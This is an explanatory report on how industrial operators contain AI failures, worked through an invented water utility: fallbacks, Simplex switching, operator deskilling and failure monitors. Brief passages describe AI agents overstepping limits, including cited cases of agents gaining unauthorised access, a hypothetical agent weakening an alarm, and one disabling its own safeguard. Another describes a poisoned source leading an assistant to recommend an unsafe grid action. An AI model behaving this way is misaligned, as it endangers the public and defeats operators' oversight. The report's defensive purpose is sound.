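# Preparing to Contain AI Failures in Industry: Runbooks, Tabletop Exercises and Automated Shutdown

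## Where AI runs in industry and how it fails

Factories, power grids, water utilities and vehicle fleets use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand, spot equipment about to break and, in some places, adjust the process itself. An AI failure here means that an AI system in use gives wrong, unsafe or no output, whether because of a fault, a changed environment or an attack. Containment means keeping the failure from spreading or doing further harm before anyone has repaired the cause. Operators prepare for it by deciding what will run the process in the AI's place and who may switch the AI off, writing down the steps, automating the most urgent ones, and rehearsing.

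Failures of this kind are more serious in a plant than in an office because a plant's operational technology (OT), meaning its computers, controllers and networks, runs physical equipment. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) contrast a bank, where a model error may send someone a pointless fraud alert, with a utility, where an error in AI-enabled controls may leave a town without power or water.

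### From the sensor to the head office

Engineers commonly describe a plant's computers with the Purdue model, which sorts them into levels by how close they are to the physical process. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, gives examples of AI at each level. The last column of the table below adds what each level contains at a water-treatment works.

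| Level | What it contains | Example of AI | At a water-treatment works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, pumps | Readings that serve as training data or reveal unusual behaviour | A chlorine sensor and a dosing pump |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, small rugged computers that each regulate one part of the process | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state | The controller that speeds the dosing pump up or down |
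| 2: local supervision | Control-room screens and the supervisory software behind them, often called SCADA | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operator | The screen that shows doses and alarms |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Databases of past measurements, production-management systems | Forecasts of maintenance needs, recommendations to operators | A forecast of when a filter will need service |
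| 4 and 5: business networks | Office IT | Language models and agents that handle paperwork and scheduling, joint analysis of plant and office data | Purchasing, rosters, reports to the regulator |

Predictive models, which learn from past measurements to estimate a number or a category, typically work at levels 0 to 3. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, typically work at levels 4 and 5, often on data that the company has exported from the plant. A language model's mistake therefore usually has to get past a person before it can affect equipment such as a pump. But this separation is weakening. According to CISA, manufacturers now build AI directly into some OT devices, and some of those devices need an internet connection to function. A level 1 controller can then depend on a computer hundreds of miles from the plant.

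### Advice, set points and agents

Containment depends more on what an AI system may do without human approval than on where it is installed. Many systems only give advice. The joint guide gives the fictional example of a model that predicts failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The risk it lists is that the company replaces equipment too early. The maintenance team can ignore the model's predictions if it goes wrong.

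An AI system can cause harm without controlling any equipment, because its bad advice can be hard to ignore. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure from the Australian research agency CSIRO, describes an electricity operator whose AI assistant draws on manuals, incident tickets and supplier notices. An attacker corrupts one of those sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. The person on shift is tired, short of time and facing too many alarms. The recommendation looks like normal procedure, so they carry it out, which puts neighbouring parts of the grid under strain.

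Other systems change set points, the values that controllers are meant to hold, such as a temperature or a chlorine concentration. The AI writes a new target, and the controller below it adjusts the process to match. These systems are attractive because no person has to approve the change, but CISA warns that problems with them can escalate before operators notice. The nine agencies advise limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, and they write that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT.

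An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose a series of actions and then carries them out through other programs, for example by querying a database, opening a work order or editing a configuration file. A bad set point is a single wrong number that a limit can catch, but an agent can cause damage anywhere its permissions give it access. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve agents, cites recent cases at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents exceeded their intended boundaries and gained unauthorised access to external systems.

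### How far adoption has gone

Pendleton and colleagues describe AI as becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They see a repeat of the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on a cyber-security problem they still struggle with. They note that AI depends on the infrastructure it helps to run, since data centres need power, water and telecommunications. They also expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in when it fails.

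Reporting from the power industry suggests that AI's current role there is more modest. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) lists setting maintenance priorities and forecasting demand among the main uses, both advisory, and finds that uneven results and the lack of an audit trail hold back wider deployment. Regulators are nevertheless uneasy. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports that New York State opened an audit on 17 September 2026 of how its gas, water and electric utilities use AI.

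A company may also run more AI than its managers know about. Thapa and colleagues use the term "shadow AI" for tools that staff adopt without approval or records, such as a public chatbot that helps an engineer troubleshoot a controller. The company can't write a shutdown procedure for a system that is missing from its inventory. More generally, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites a World Economic Forum survey in which 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cyber security significantly in the coming year, but only 37% had a process for evaluating the security of AI.

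*Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026), an announcement from the consultancy Gartner, predicts that this will happen in 2028 or earlier. It gives no probability or method and refers readers to a longer report for Gartner's clients. It does describe a plausible mechanism, in which a predictive model on a power grid misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and disconnects whole regions that were in no danger. The forecast is useful as a scenario to prepare for, but it is poor evidence of how likely that scenario is.

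### Northmere Water, an invented company

The examples and calculations from here on use an invented company, Northmere Water, which runs twelve water-treatment works. At each one, an AI system sets the doses of a coagulant, which makes fine dirt clump together so that filters can catch it, and chlorine, which kills germs. One vendor supplies the AI for all twelve, and it runs on one shared cloud service. Every five minutes, the service receives measurements of flow, cloudiness and chlorine from each works and sends back new set points, which a local controller uses to drive the dosing pumps.

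Each works is a site, meaning one plant, facility or vehicle that runs its own copy of an AI system or depends on a shared one. Northmere's staff can see the doses on their screens and change the local controllers, but the vendor owns the model and updates it from time to time. This arrangement is cheap and easy to maintain, but it means all twelve works share several causes of failure.

### Loud failures and silent ones

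If Northmere loses its connection to the cloud, new set points stop arriving, and a well-designed screen shows the loss within minutes. Even this failure can go unnoticed, because many controllers keep the last value they received. The dose then stays steady and looks normal while the river changes.

Whether anyone notices a faulty update depends on the size of the error. Gartner mentions a flawed update script and a misplaced decimal as possible causes of the national shutdown it predicts. If a misplaced decimal raises Northmere's coagulant dose from 30 to 300 milligrams per litre, the pumps run at full speed and somebody notices. If a flaw in the script raises it from 30 to 33, the works may run at that dose for months.

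Bad sensor data is harder to notice, because the AI can work exactly as designed and still produce the wrong result. Suppose the chlorine target at a water works is 1.0 milligram per litre and the sensor has begun to read 20% low. The AI raises the dose until the sensor shows 1.0, but the water then contains 1.0 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 milligrams per litre. If the sensor instead reads 25% high, the AI settles at 1.0 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8 milligrams per litre, and customers get less disinfectant than the engineers planned. In both cases the screen and the log show the target value. Only a second instrument or a hand-held test can reveal the error, which is why CISA recommends that operators learn to check AI output against alternative sensors, including their own senses.

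Drift is the slow loss of accuracy that occurs when current data no longer resembles the model's training data. Changes in the plant or the outside world can cause it. If Northmere starts drawing water from a second river, its AI will keep issuing doses suited to the first, with high confidence. Extreme events cause the same problem suddenly. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI designed for statistical uncertainty struggles with cascading failures and crises that exceed its training assumptions. A flood that muddies the river and cuts the power would be such a case, and it is also when operators would most want to rely on automation.

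Attackers can deliberately cause any of these symptoms by tampering with the data, the model or the software around it. They can also attack language models through prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that the model will read. An intruder who wants to do lasting damage has reason to keep the effect small enough to be mistaken for drift.

Criminals' use of AI to carry out attacks is a separate problem from AI failure, and it calls for ordinary cyber defence. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports the security firm Dragos's findings about intruders who used AI-generated scripts to locate a control platform connected to a water utility's operations. The AI was the intruders' tool, so the utility had no AI of its own to switch off. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report of November 2026,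 describes such attacks on industrial controllers as a present danger.

An agent that exceeds its task may cause no visible change in the process. For example, Northmere might ask an agent to reduce nuisance alarms, and the agent might raise the limit on an alarm that mattered. The water would be fine that day, and the harm would come weeks later, when the alarm failed to sound. Reconstructing such a case depends on the logs, and CISA recommends that operators log an AI system under a separate identity from any person or ordinary machine.

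Conventional security tools do little against silent failures because they are designed to detect unauthorised users. *AI Guardrails #1*, from the water-engineering consultancy West Yost, points out that AI is an authorised system that can drift, hallucinate and degrade. More sensitive monitoring helps up to a point but raises more false alarms, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) expects this trade-off to get harder to manage as AI systems grow. The same paper warns that an AI system's providers and users may both be unable to detect incidents whose effects are spread thinly. An example would be slightly wrong doses at twelve water treatment works, each within the normal range for its site.

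### The incident cycle

Organisations have long handled computer incidents in a cycle. They prepare, detect a problem, contain it, restore normal service and review what happened, then use the review to prepare better for the next incident. The US standards institute NIST drew this process as a circle in its 2012 guide. *NIST SP 800-61 Revision 3* (Larson, 2025) lists the 2012 guide's four phases, one of which combines containment and recovery.

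NIST replaced its circular incident response model in April 2025. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, explain that the old model suited a time when incidents were rare and narrow and recovery took a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and teams should share lessons as soon as they learn them. The new model has six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The first three are part of everyday risk management. NIST lets organisations use whichever model suits them, and the older one is still easier for a plant operator to follow.

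A plan that borrows this cycle from cyber security may never start when an AI system fails. NIST defines an incident as an event that endangers information or information systems "without lawful authority", or that breaks or threatens to break laws or security policies. A dosing model that drifts is still authorised to run and breaks no policy. *Beyond Predictable Paths* uses a more suitable definition from the OECD, under which an incident is an event involving an AI system in which harm occurred, and adds that near misses are worth studying too. Northmere would do well to trigger its procedure based on the state of the water, whether or not anyone suspects an intruder.

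Once the procedure starts, AI makes several of the steps harder. Engineers normally confirm a fault by reproducing it. Developers of language models usually build randomness into the output, so the same question can produce a different answer the second time, and a clean test is weak evidence that there is no fault. A predictive model like Northmere's generally gives the same output for the same input until the vendor next updates it.

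Finding the cause of a failure is also harder with AI. An engineer can read the rule that made a conventional controller open a valve, but a trained model has no such rule to read, and CISA lists longer recovery among the consequences. Research on explaining AI decisions continues, but the agencies say it is unclear whether the results will be adequate for OT. Good records would help, but an expert who spoke to Wilden doubted that most utilities have the records to work out afterwards what an AI system read, what it did and why. Thapa and colleagues recommend that responders treat the model, its data, prompts, outputs, information sources and tool permissions as possible parts of the incident, and preserve the evidence.

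The operator may be unable to repair the AI itself. Gekker and colleagues divide the work by what each party controls. The company that uses the AI can disable the application or cut its connections to other systems. The provider can retrain the model, roll it back to an earlier version or restrict what an agent may do. Several of them disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security services and would gain from more demand for response plans. Their division is still hard to dispute, because Northmere cannot retrain a model it does not possess. It can stop using the doses within minutes but may then wait days for the vendor to explain them.

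Agents add to the difficulty. *AIR* (2026), a paper on incident response for agents that run on language models, finds that traditional methods are hard to apply to them directly. It proposes linking detection, containment and recovery to new guardrails, so that the agent does not repeat the failure. Whatever kind of AI a plant uses, containment has to work before anybody understands the cause of a failure, because the cause may be found late or not at all.

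### The joint guidance of December 2025

The levels and several of the warnings above come from the main international guide on AI in OT. Nine agencies from seven countries published it on 3 December 2025: CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency's AI security centre from the United States, and the national cyber-security authorities of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. BP, Cisco and several security vendors contributed. The guide is voluntary and covers machine learning, language models and agents.

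The agencies set out four principles. Operators should understand AI, including the danger that staff lose the manual skills they would need during an outage. They should ask whether a particular use of AI in the plant is worthwhile, or whether an established technology would do. They should set up governance that includes clear roles and tests on non-production equipment before the system goes live. And they should build in oversight and failsafes.

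CISA tells operators to negotiate contracts that disclose a product's AI features, to ask whether the product can work without a constant link to the vendor's cloud, and to keep the ability to switch AI features off. Vendors should also tell customers when they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. On networks, the agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI, so that the AI has no standing connection back in. Northmere's arrangement falls short of this because it needs a return path for the set points. The same is true of any cloud service that controls equipment directly.

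The agencies assume that a new AI system inevitably creates new ways for the whole plant to fail. They advise operators to identify thresholds at which the process reverts to conventional automation or manual control. They also advise operators to add the AI's failure states, "including how to bypass or replace an AI system", to their existing procedures for incident response and functional safety, the engineering discipline that protects people and property from equipment that malfunctions. The people who already plan for burst pipes and stuck valves then plan for AI failures too, instead of leaving them to a separate AI policy.

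The guide leaves the thresholds and steps to the operator because each sector has its own safe states. Thapa and colleagues see a general weakness in such guidance, which they call a principle-to-procedure gap. Principles such as human oversight often come without instructions on how to log evidence, escalate a decision, activate a fallback or roll back a change while the plant keeps running. Northmere can start closing that gap by adding "dosing AI wrong" and "dosing AI absent" to its list of failures, which already covers pumps and power supplies, and by setting out how to treat the water safely in each case.

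## What takes over when the AI is switched off

Once Northmere has "dosing AI absent" on its list of failures, it has to decide what will treat the water instead, which means choosing a safe state and a fallback. The safe state is a condition in which the physical process can remain without causing harm. The fallback is the conventional or manual control method that takes over when somebody switches the AI off. CISA wants operators to have a way back to conventional or manual control, and to keep control of critical functions even when a vendor hosts the AI in the cloud.

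Operators have three basic designs. They can stop the process, as a packaging line might when its camera system fails. They can switch to a fixed rule in the local controller that does a cruder version of the AI's job. Or they can have a person run the process by hand. Many plants would combine the three by running on the fixed rule, having someone correct it every few hours, and shutting down only if that proves inadequate.

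The faster a process can go wrong, the fewer options there are for what takes over from the AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on process plants and flight decks, recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. Manual shutdown is workable if the process can wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advised against building the process.

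### When "off" is not safe

Bainbridge gave an aircraft in flight as an example of something nobody can simply stop, and a cement kiln is another. The kiln is a long steel tube, lined with heat-resistant brick, that turns slowly while the material inside reaches about 1,450°C. If the fuel stops and the kiln cools too fast, the bricks can crack and fall out. If the tube stops turning while it is hot, it can sag under its own weight. To shut down safely, the kiln must keep turning slowly and cool gradually, which requires power and working controls. If the AI system that sets the fuel feed is switched off, something else has to control the feed while the kiln cools.

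At a water works, switching "off" could mean stopping only the chlorine pump or stopping the whole works. If the pump stops while water keeps flowing, customers receive undisinfected water. Stopping the whole works is safer, but only until the stored water runs out. Suppose one of Northmere's works treats 500 cubic metres an hour and has a storage tank that holds 6,000. A full tank lasts 6,000 ÷ 500 = 12 hours. If the tank is half full and evening demand is 750 cubic metres an hour, it lasts 4 hours. After that the pipes lose pressure, and dirty groundwater can seep in through leaks.

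When a driverless car stops in a traffic lane, other vehicles can hit it or get stuck behind it, as has sometimes happened with robotaxis. The hard shoulder is a better place to stop, but to get there the car has to steer, brake and monitor the surrounding traffic, and the failed AI system may have been doing all three. In that case, the designer needs a second, simpler system that can pull the car over, or brake in the lane as a last resort.

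### Stop categories for machinery

Machine builders distinguish three ways of stopping a machine. *How machines stop in emergency situations*, a trade-press article from Control Design, describes them as defined in NFPA 79, a US standard for industrial machinery. *Stop Categories*, a page in a manual from the robot maker Universal Robots, describes the same three under the international standard IEC 60204-1.

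| Category | How the machine stops | Power to the drives afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Uncontrolled: the power goes off immediately | Off |
| 1 | Controlled: the drives bring the machine to rest | Off once the machine has stopped |
| 2 | Controlled: the drives bring the machine to rest | On |

A category 0 stop relies on the least equipment, but the machine's momentum and brakes determine where it comes to rest. A category 1 stop is gentler but requires the drives and their controller to still be working. A category 2 stop allows a quick restart but leaves the machine able to move.

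Without safety-rated equipment to monitor the stopped machine, a category 2 stop is a poor response to an AI failure, because the drives still have power and could act on the next wrong command. wenglor's *Stop Category*, a sensor maker's glossary entry, rules out category 2 for stopping in the event of danger. OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, describes robots that use it to protect people, but with this monitoring in place. The robot stands still with its power on when a worker comes near, and any movement triggers an immediate stop. It may resume by itself once the worker has left.

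These categories cover moving parts only. For the hot cement kiln, the textbook emergency stop is the one that bends the tube.

### Safety instrumented systems

Plants that handle heat, pressure or chemicals commonly have a safety instrumented system, a separate, simple control system that brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. It typically has sensors and logic that detect a dangerous condition, and final elements, such as valves, that act on the process, according to *Functional safety*, a page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). HSE treats the standard IEC 61508 as the general benchmark for safety-related electronics and IEC 61511 as its version for the process industry. IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the first part of IEC 61511, sets requirements for designing, installing, operating and maintaining such a system so that it can be trusted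 to "achieve or maintain a safe state". Maintaining a safe state matters for processes like the kiln, which must keep running in some form to stay safe.

At Northmere, the system might have its own chlorine sensor at the outlet of each works. If chlorine fell below 0.5 milligrams per litre, it would close the outlet valve. If chlorine rose above 3, it would stop the chlorine pump and close the same valve. It would respond the same way whether the cause was the AI, a worn pump or an operator's typing error, which makes it a good last defence against failures that nobody foresaw. Northmere should keep AI out of this system, because CISA warns that AI may not meet the strict safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

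A safety instrumented system has two weaknesses as a defence against AI failure. It reacts only to what it measures, so it will never trip when a coagulant dose creeps from 30 to 33 milligrams per litre. At a water works, it also protects customers by cutting off the supply, after which they have only the water left in the storage tank. Northmere needs a safeguard that acts sooner and keeps the water flowing.

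### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha described such a design in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, which Sha supervised, defines the design, called the Simplex architecture, as a way of combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for trying out complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software while it ran. An AI controller poses the same problem because it may perform better than the controller it replaces, but nobody can guarantee what it will do.

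With Northmere's chlorine dose as the example, the design works like this:

1. The vendor's AI calculates a dose every five minutes. Northmere treats this controller as untrusted.
2. A simple controller at the works calculates its own dose from a rule that engineers can check completely.
3. A monitor reads the state of the process and works out whether the simple controller could still keep the water within limits if it took over at the next check.
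4. While the answer is yes, the pump follows the AI. Before the answer becomes no, the monitor gives the pump to the simple controller.

The switch has to happen before the process reaches its limit. Suppose the AI starts to underdose, so that chlorine at the outlet falls by 0.02 milligrams per litre every minute, and water takes ten minutes to travel from the dosing point to the outlet. Underdosed water will keep arriving for ten minutes after the switch, lowering the level by another 0.2. The monitor checks only every five minutes, so the level can fall a further 0.1 before the switch happens. To keep the level from falling below a limit of 0.5, the monitor must be set to switch at 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8 milligrams per litre. If the switch happened at 0.5, the level would fall to 0.3 even with the right dose going in.

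This calculation assumes that the dose cannot change any faster. If the AI could cut the dose to zero at once, the outlet sensor would show nothing unusual for ten minutes, and by then the pipe would be full of unchlorinated water. So the local controller has to reject sudden changes, whatever the AI sends. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses the term shielding for this kind of protection, which rejects or alters individual commands without replacing the controller that issues them.

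A controller's region of attraction is the set of conditions from which it can bring the process back to where it should be. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that the part of this region that engineers can certify limits how much freedom the untrusted controller gets. If they can certify only a small region, the monitor has to switch early and often, and the plant loses much of the benefit of its AI. They therefore keep several trusted controllers and choose between them according to conditions. In tests on path-following for mobile robots, the design kept the system safe when they injected faults. Deciding whether to switch took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between control actions.

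Computing time is therefore unlikely to be a problem for a water works, where changes take minutes. Working out the region is harder. Engineers can write down how a robot moves, but they rely on local experience to predict how a river in flood will use up chlorine, so Northmere would have to choose cautious limits.

### Why the trusted controller should be simple

Another way to guard against a bad controller is to build several different ones and let them vote. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's paper, reports Sha's finding that dividing resources among different versions can raise or lower reliability. A simple, reliable core that secures the critical functions matters more.

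A rough calculation shows that voting among three programs can be riskier than relying on one. Suppose a single program, built with the whole budget, has a 10% chance of failing during a year. If the company splits that budget between three programs, and a third of the effort triples the failure rate, each program has a 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% chance of failing. The vote fails if at least two programs fail, which has a probability of 3 × 0.271² × 0.729 + 0.271³, or about 18%. That is nearly double the risk of the single program, even on the generous assumption that the three programs fail independently.

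A simple controller needs so little effort that the budget is hardly a constraint. It can also do much less than the AI. The safe controller does not have to match the advanced one's functions, an asymmetry that the 2026 paper on learning-enabled systems calls fundamental to Simplex. For example, Northmere's fallback can waste chemicals as long as the water stays safe.

### What must hold for the switch to work

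The monitor needs accurate measurements of the process. If it relies on the same faulty chlorine sensor as the AI, it will not detect the problem. A second sensor solves this, as long as it does not share the first one's fault. It also helps if the simple controller does not use the suspect measurement, such as by following a rule that depends only on flow.

The AI must have no way to change the monitor, the switch or the simple controller. This is easy to arrange for a model that only sends one number every five minutes, but an agent with permission to edit configuration files could disable its safeguard during routine maintenance. Northmere also has to keep the fallback off the cloud service, or one outage would take down both the AI and its replacement.

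The simple controller should run continuously in the background, so it has current measurements when it takes over. A person has to decide when to return control to the AI, because an automatic return could make the plant switch back and forth between two doses. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* notes that engineers must design the switching rule for each system, so Northmere can't buy a rule that works for every system.

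### Falling back on people

A company can avoid much of this engineering by making a person the fallback. Bainbridge's paper explains why that may fail. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially judging when and how far to adjust a control. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it swing around the target. After years of watching automation, a once-skilled operator may overshoot too, and then have trouble telling whether a swing comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction.

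Knowledge also fades when people don't use it, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators who ran the plant before automation still have that knowledge. Bainbridge worried that the automated systems of 1983 depended on it and that later generations of operators would never acquire it. Even a skilled operator needs time to learn what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for the process, but operators who take over after an AI failure have no advance warning.

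The operator may also discover a fault late, because automatic control can correct for it as it develops, hiding the trend until the fault is beyond control. Operators cannot reliably watch for such faults, since even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on an uneventful display for more than about half an hour. When the operator has to take over, something is usually wrong with the plant, so the job needs more skill than usual from someone who has had less practice.

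### Evidence from cockpits and clinics

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) measured how well these skills survive. The researchers put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and took away different layers of automation. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with all the flying aids off, but the group's hand-eye skills held up well. When flying an arrival by hand from basic instruments, the pilots strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses, though they missed more speed and altitude targets than on autopilot.

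The pilots did much worse at the thinking part of the job. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one completed the procedure without a significant error. Seven missed the point where they should have abandoned the landing, and three descended below the permitted minimum. The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the automatic warnings. When an altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, and 12 left their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 flew on until the stall warning went off.

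The study had no group of pilots who had flown without automation, so it cannot prove that automation caused the errors. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more from the flight did make more navigation errors. This fits the idea that passive supervision erodes skill, but with 16 people the evidence is modest. If the pattern carries over to a water works, Northmere's operators will still know how to turn down a pump. They are more likely to have trouble working out the right dose or noticing that a sensor is wrong.

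*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. The centres switched the AI on for some days and off for others. The study compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 examinations each.

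That is a large drop for three months, and loss of skill may not fully explain it. The study did not randomly assign patients to the "before" and "after" periods. Poland suspended a screening programme during the study, and the centres took in many more patients from their waiting lists. Detection fell most at the centres that had started highest, which could mean their earlier rates were high partly by chance. Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier, and a change in the patients would explain that as well as a change in the doctors.

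By contrast, a Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill after AI was removed. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal, a difference well within chance. Among less experienced doctors the share rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but that rise almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that skill may dip while doctors are using AI on other patients and recover once it is removed.

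*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study, so the medical case is unsettled. The timing in the Polish study is more relevant to a plant, because an AI failure would catch operators while they still relied on it, without months of unaided work to recover their skills. The doctors in that study also kept working without AI on many days, whereas Northmere's operators might go years without setting a dose themselves.

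### Practice and what it costs

People keep skills that they practise. *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 57 airline pilots with contrasting levels of practice and training, and found that these levels significantly affected how well they flew by hand. To maintain manual skills, Bainbridge proposed letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them a simulator where that was impractical. A very basic simulator can teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions.

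Practising familiar faults may help little. In Casner and colleagues' study, pilots whose airlines had trained them on puzzling instrument readings handled the failures no better than the other pilots. The researchers suspect that such training covers only a few standard cases. In a useful session for Northmere, a trainer would falsify one reading, on a simulator or under close supervision, without telling the operator which one.

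Practice takes staff time. If each of the twelve works has five operators, and each operator doses by hand for an hour every two weeks over 46 weeks of the year, the total is 60 × 23 = 1,380 hours. The operators are on shift anyway, but supervising every session would take up most of an engineer's working year. The company also loses the AI's savings during those hours and accepts a slightly higher risk of a dosing mistake. Bainbridge observed that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the most spending on training. A manager whose system has run well for three years will be tempted to cut that spending.

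### Dosing by fixed ratio

Northmere's best fallback is fixed-ratio dosing, a simple rule with a person checking it. The local controller adds a set amount of chemical to each cubic metre of water. At a coagulant dose of 30 grams per cubic metre (30 milligrams per litre), the pump must deliver 15 kilograms an hour when the flow is 500 cubic metres an hour, and the controller raises that to 18 kilograms if the flow rises to 600. The controller needs a flow meter wired directly to it, the ratio in its own memory, and a switch that makes it ignore set points from the cloud. Northmere's engineers should set the ratio, because the last value the AI sent may be faulty.

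The rule adjusts for changes in flow, but not for what is in the river. Suppose the water normally uses up 0.8 milligrams per litre of chlorine before it reaches the outlet. A ratio of 1.8 then leaves the target of 1.0. If muddy water uses up 1.4, the same ratio leaves 0.4 and the safety instrumented system closes the valve. Northmere could set the fallback at 2.2, which would leave 1.4 on a normal day and 0.8 on the muddy one. That takes 22% more chlorine, and some customers will complain about the taste.

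Operators can't add extra coagulant just to be safe, because too much can stop the dirt from clumping, as too little can. Northmere needs a table of doses for clear, cloudy and very muddy water, and someone at each works who can do a jar test, which means stirring river samples with different doses to see which settles best. Operators also need hand-held chlorine tests, enough chemical in stock for the heavier doses, and a rule for when to stop using the ratio, close the intake and supply water from the storage tank. Pumps wear, so staff should regularly measure how much each one delivers. They should also run every works on the ratio for a full day a few times a year, including at least one day when the river is high.

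## Deciding when to stop and who may do it

Northmere's fixed-ratio dosing is useful only if somebody switches to it in time. That person relies on a monitor, a check separate from the AI that raises an alarm when the AI's output or the process leaves set bounds. A monitor can detect a fault only by comparing a measurement or a dose with its expected value, and every way of setting that value misses some faults.

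### Four ways to detect a failure

The simplest monitor uses fixed bounds. Northmere might accept any coagulant dose between 15 and 60 milligrams per litre. A dose of 300 would set off the alarm, but a dose of 33 on a day that needs 30 would not. Nor would a dose of 20 on a day when the river is so muddy that it needs 50. Fixed bounds also miss a value that has stopped updating, so the local controller should check that each set point has a recent time stamp. CISA recommends safe operating bounds and expects operators to move on to detecting subtler anomalies as they gain experience.

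A second method compares the AI's dose with one from a simple model, such as a formula that estimates the dose from the cloudiness of the river. An alarm that sounds when the two differ by more than 25% would catch the dose of 20 on the muddy day but still miss the dose of 33. Northmere can't tighten the limit much, because it bought the AI for the days when the AI does better than a formula, and on those days the two should disagree. If both use the same faulty sensor, they may also agree on the wrong dose.

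Statistical process control, which factories have used since the 1920s, can find smaller errors. Staff record how a number normally varies and then look for values that are unlikely to occur by chance. Suppose the difference between the AI's average daily dose and the formula's is normally zero on average, with a standard deviation of 2 milligrams per litre. A basic control chart raises an alarm when the difference exceeds three standard deviations, or 6 milligrams per litre. If a fault adds 3 milligrams per litre to every dose, the difference will exceed 6 on only about one day in 15.

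A cumulative chart is faster. Each day it takes the difference, subtracts 1 and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero. A second total does the same for doses that are too low. The alarm sounds when either total reaches 10. The fault adds about 2 a day, so the chart detects it in roughly six days, while a system with no fault sets off a false alarm about once in 465 days. These figures assume that each day's variation is independent of the day before, but rivers stay muddy for days at a time, so the real chart would raise more false alarms. The chart's baseline also comes from past records, so it will never flag a fault that was there from the start.

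Drift tests compare the AI's recent inputs with the data the vendor used to train it, and raise an alarm when the two no longer look alike. If Northmere began to draw on a second river, a drift test might detect the change before the doses went wrong. It would miss a change that no sensor measures, even if that change altered the right dose. It would also raise alarms over harmless changes, such as an unusually cold spring. Northmere needs a summary of the training data to run the test, and should ask for one in its contract with the vendor.

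### What an alarm is worth

Suppose Northmere combines these methods into one monitor, and the AI at each works has a dangerous fault on 1 day in 1,000. The monitor catches 95% of faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of days without a fault. Twelve works run for a combined 12 × 365 = 4,380 days a year, which gives the following averages.

| | Days a year | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous fault | 4.4 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
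| No fault | 4,375.6 | 43.8 | 4,331.9 |

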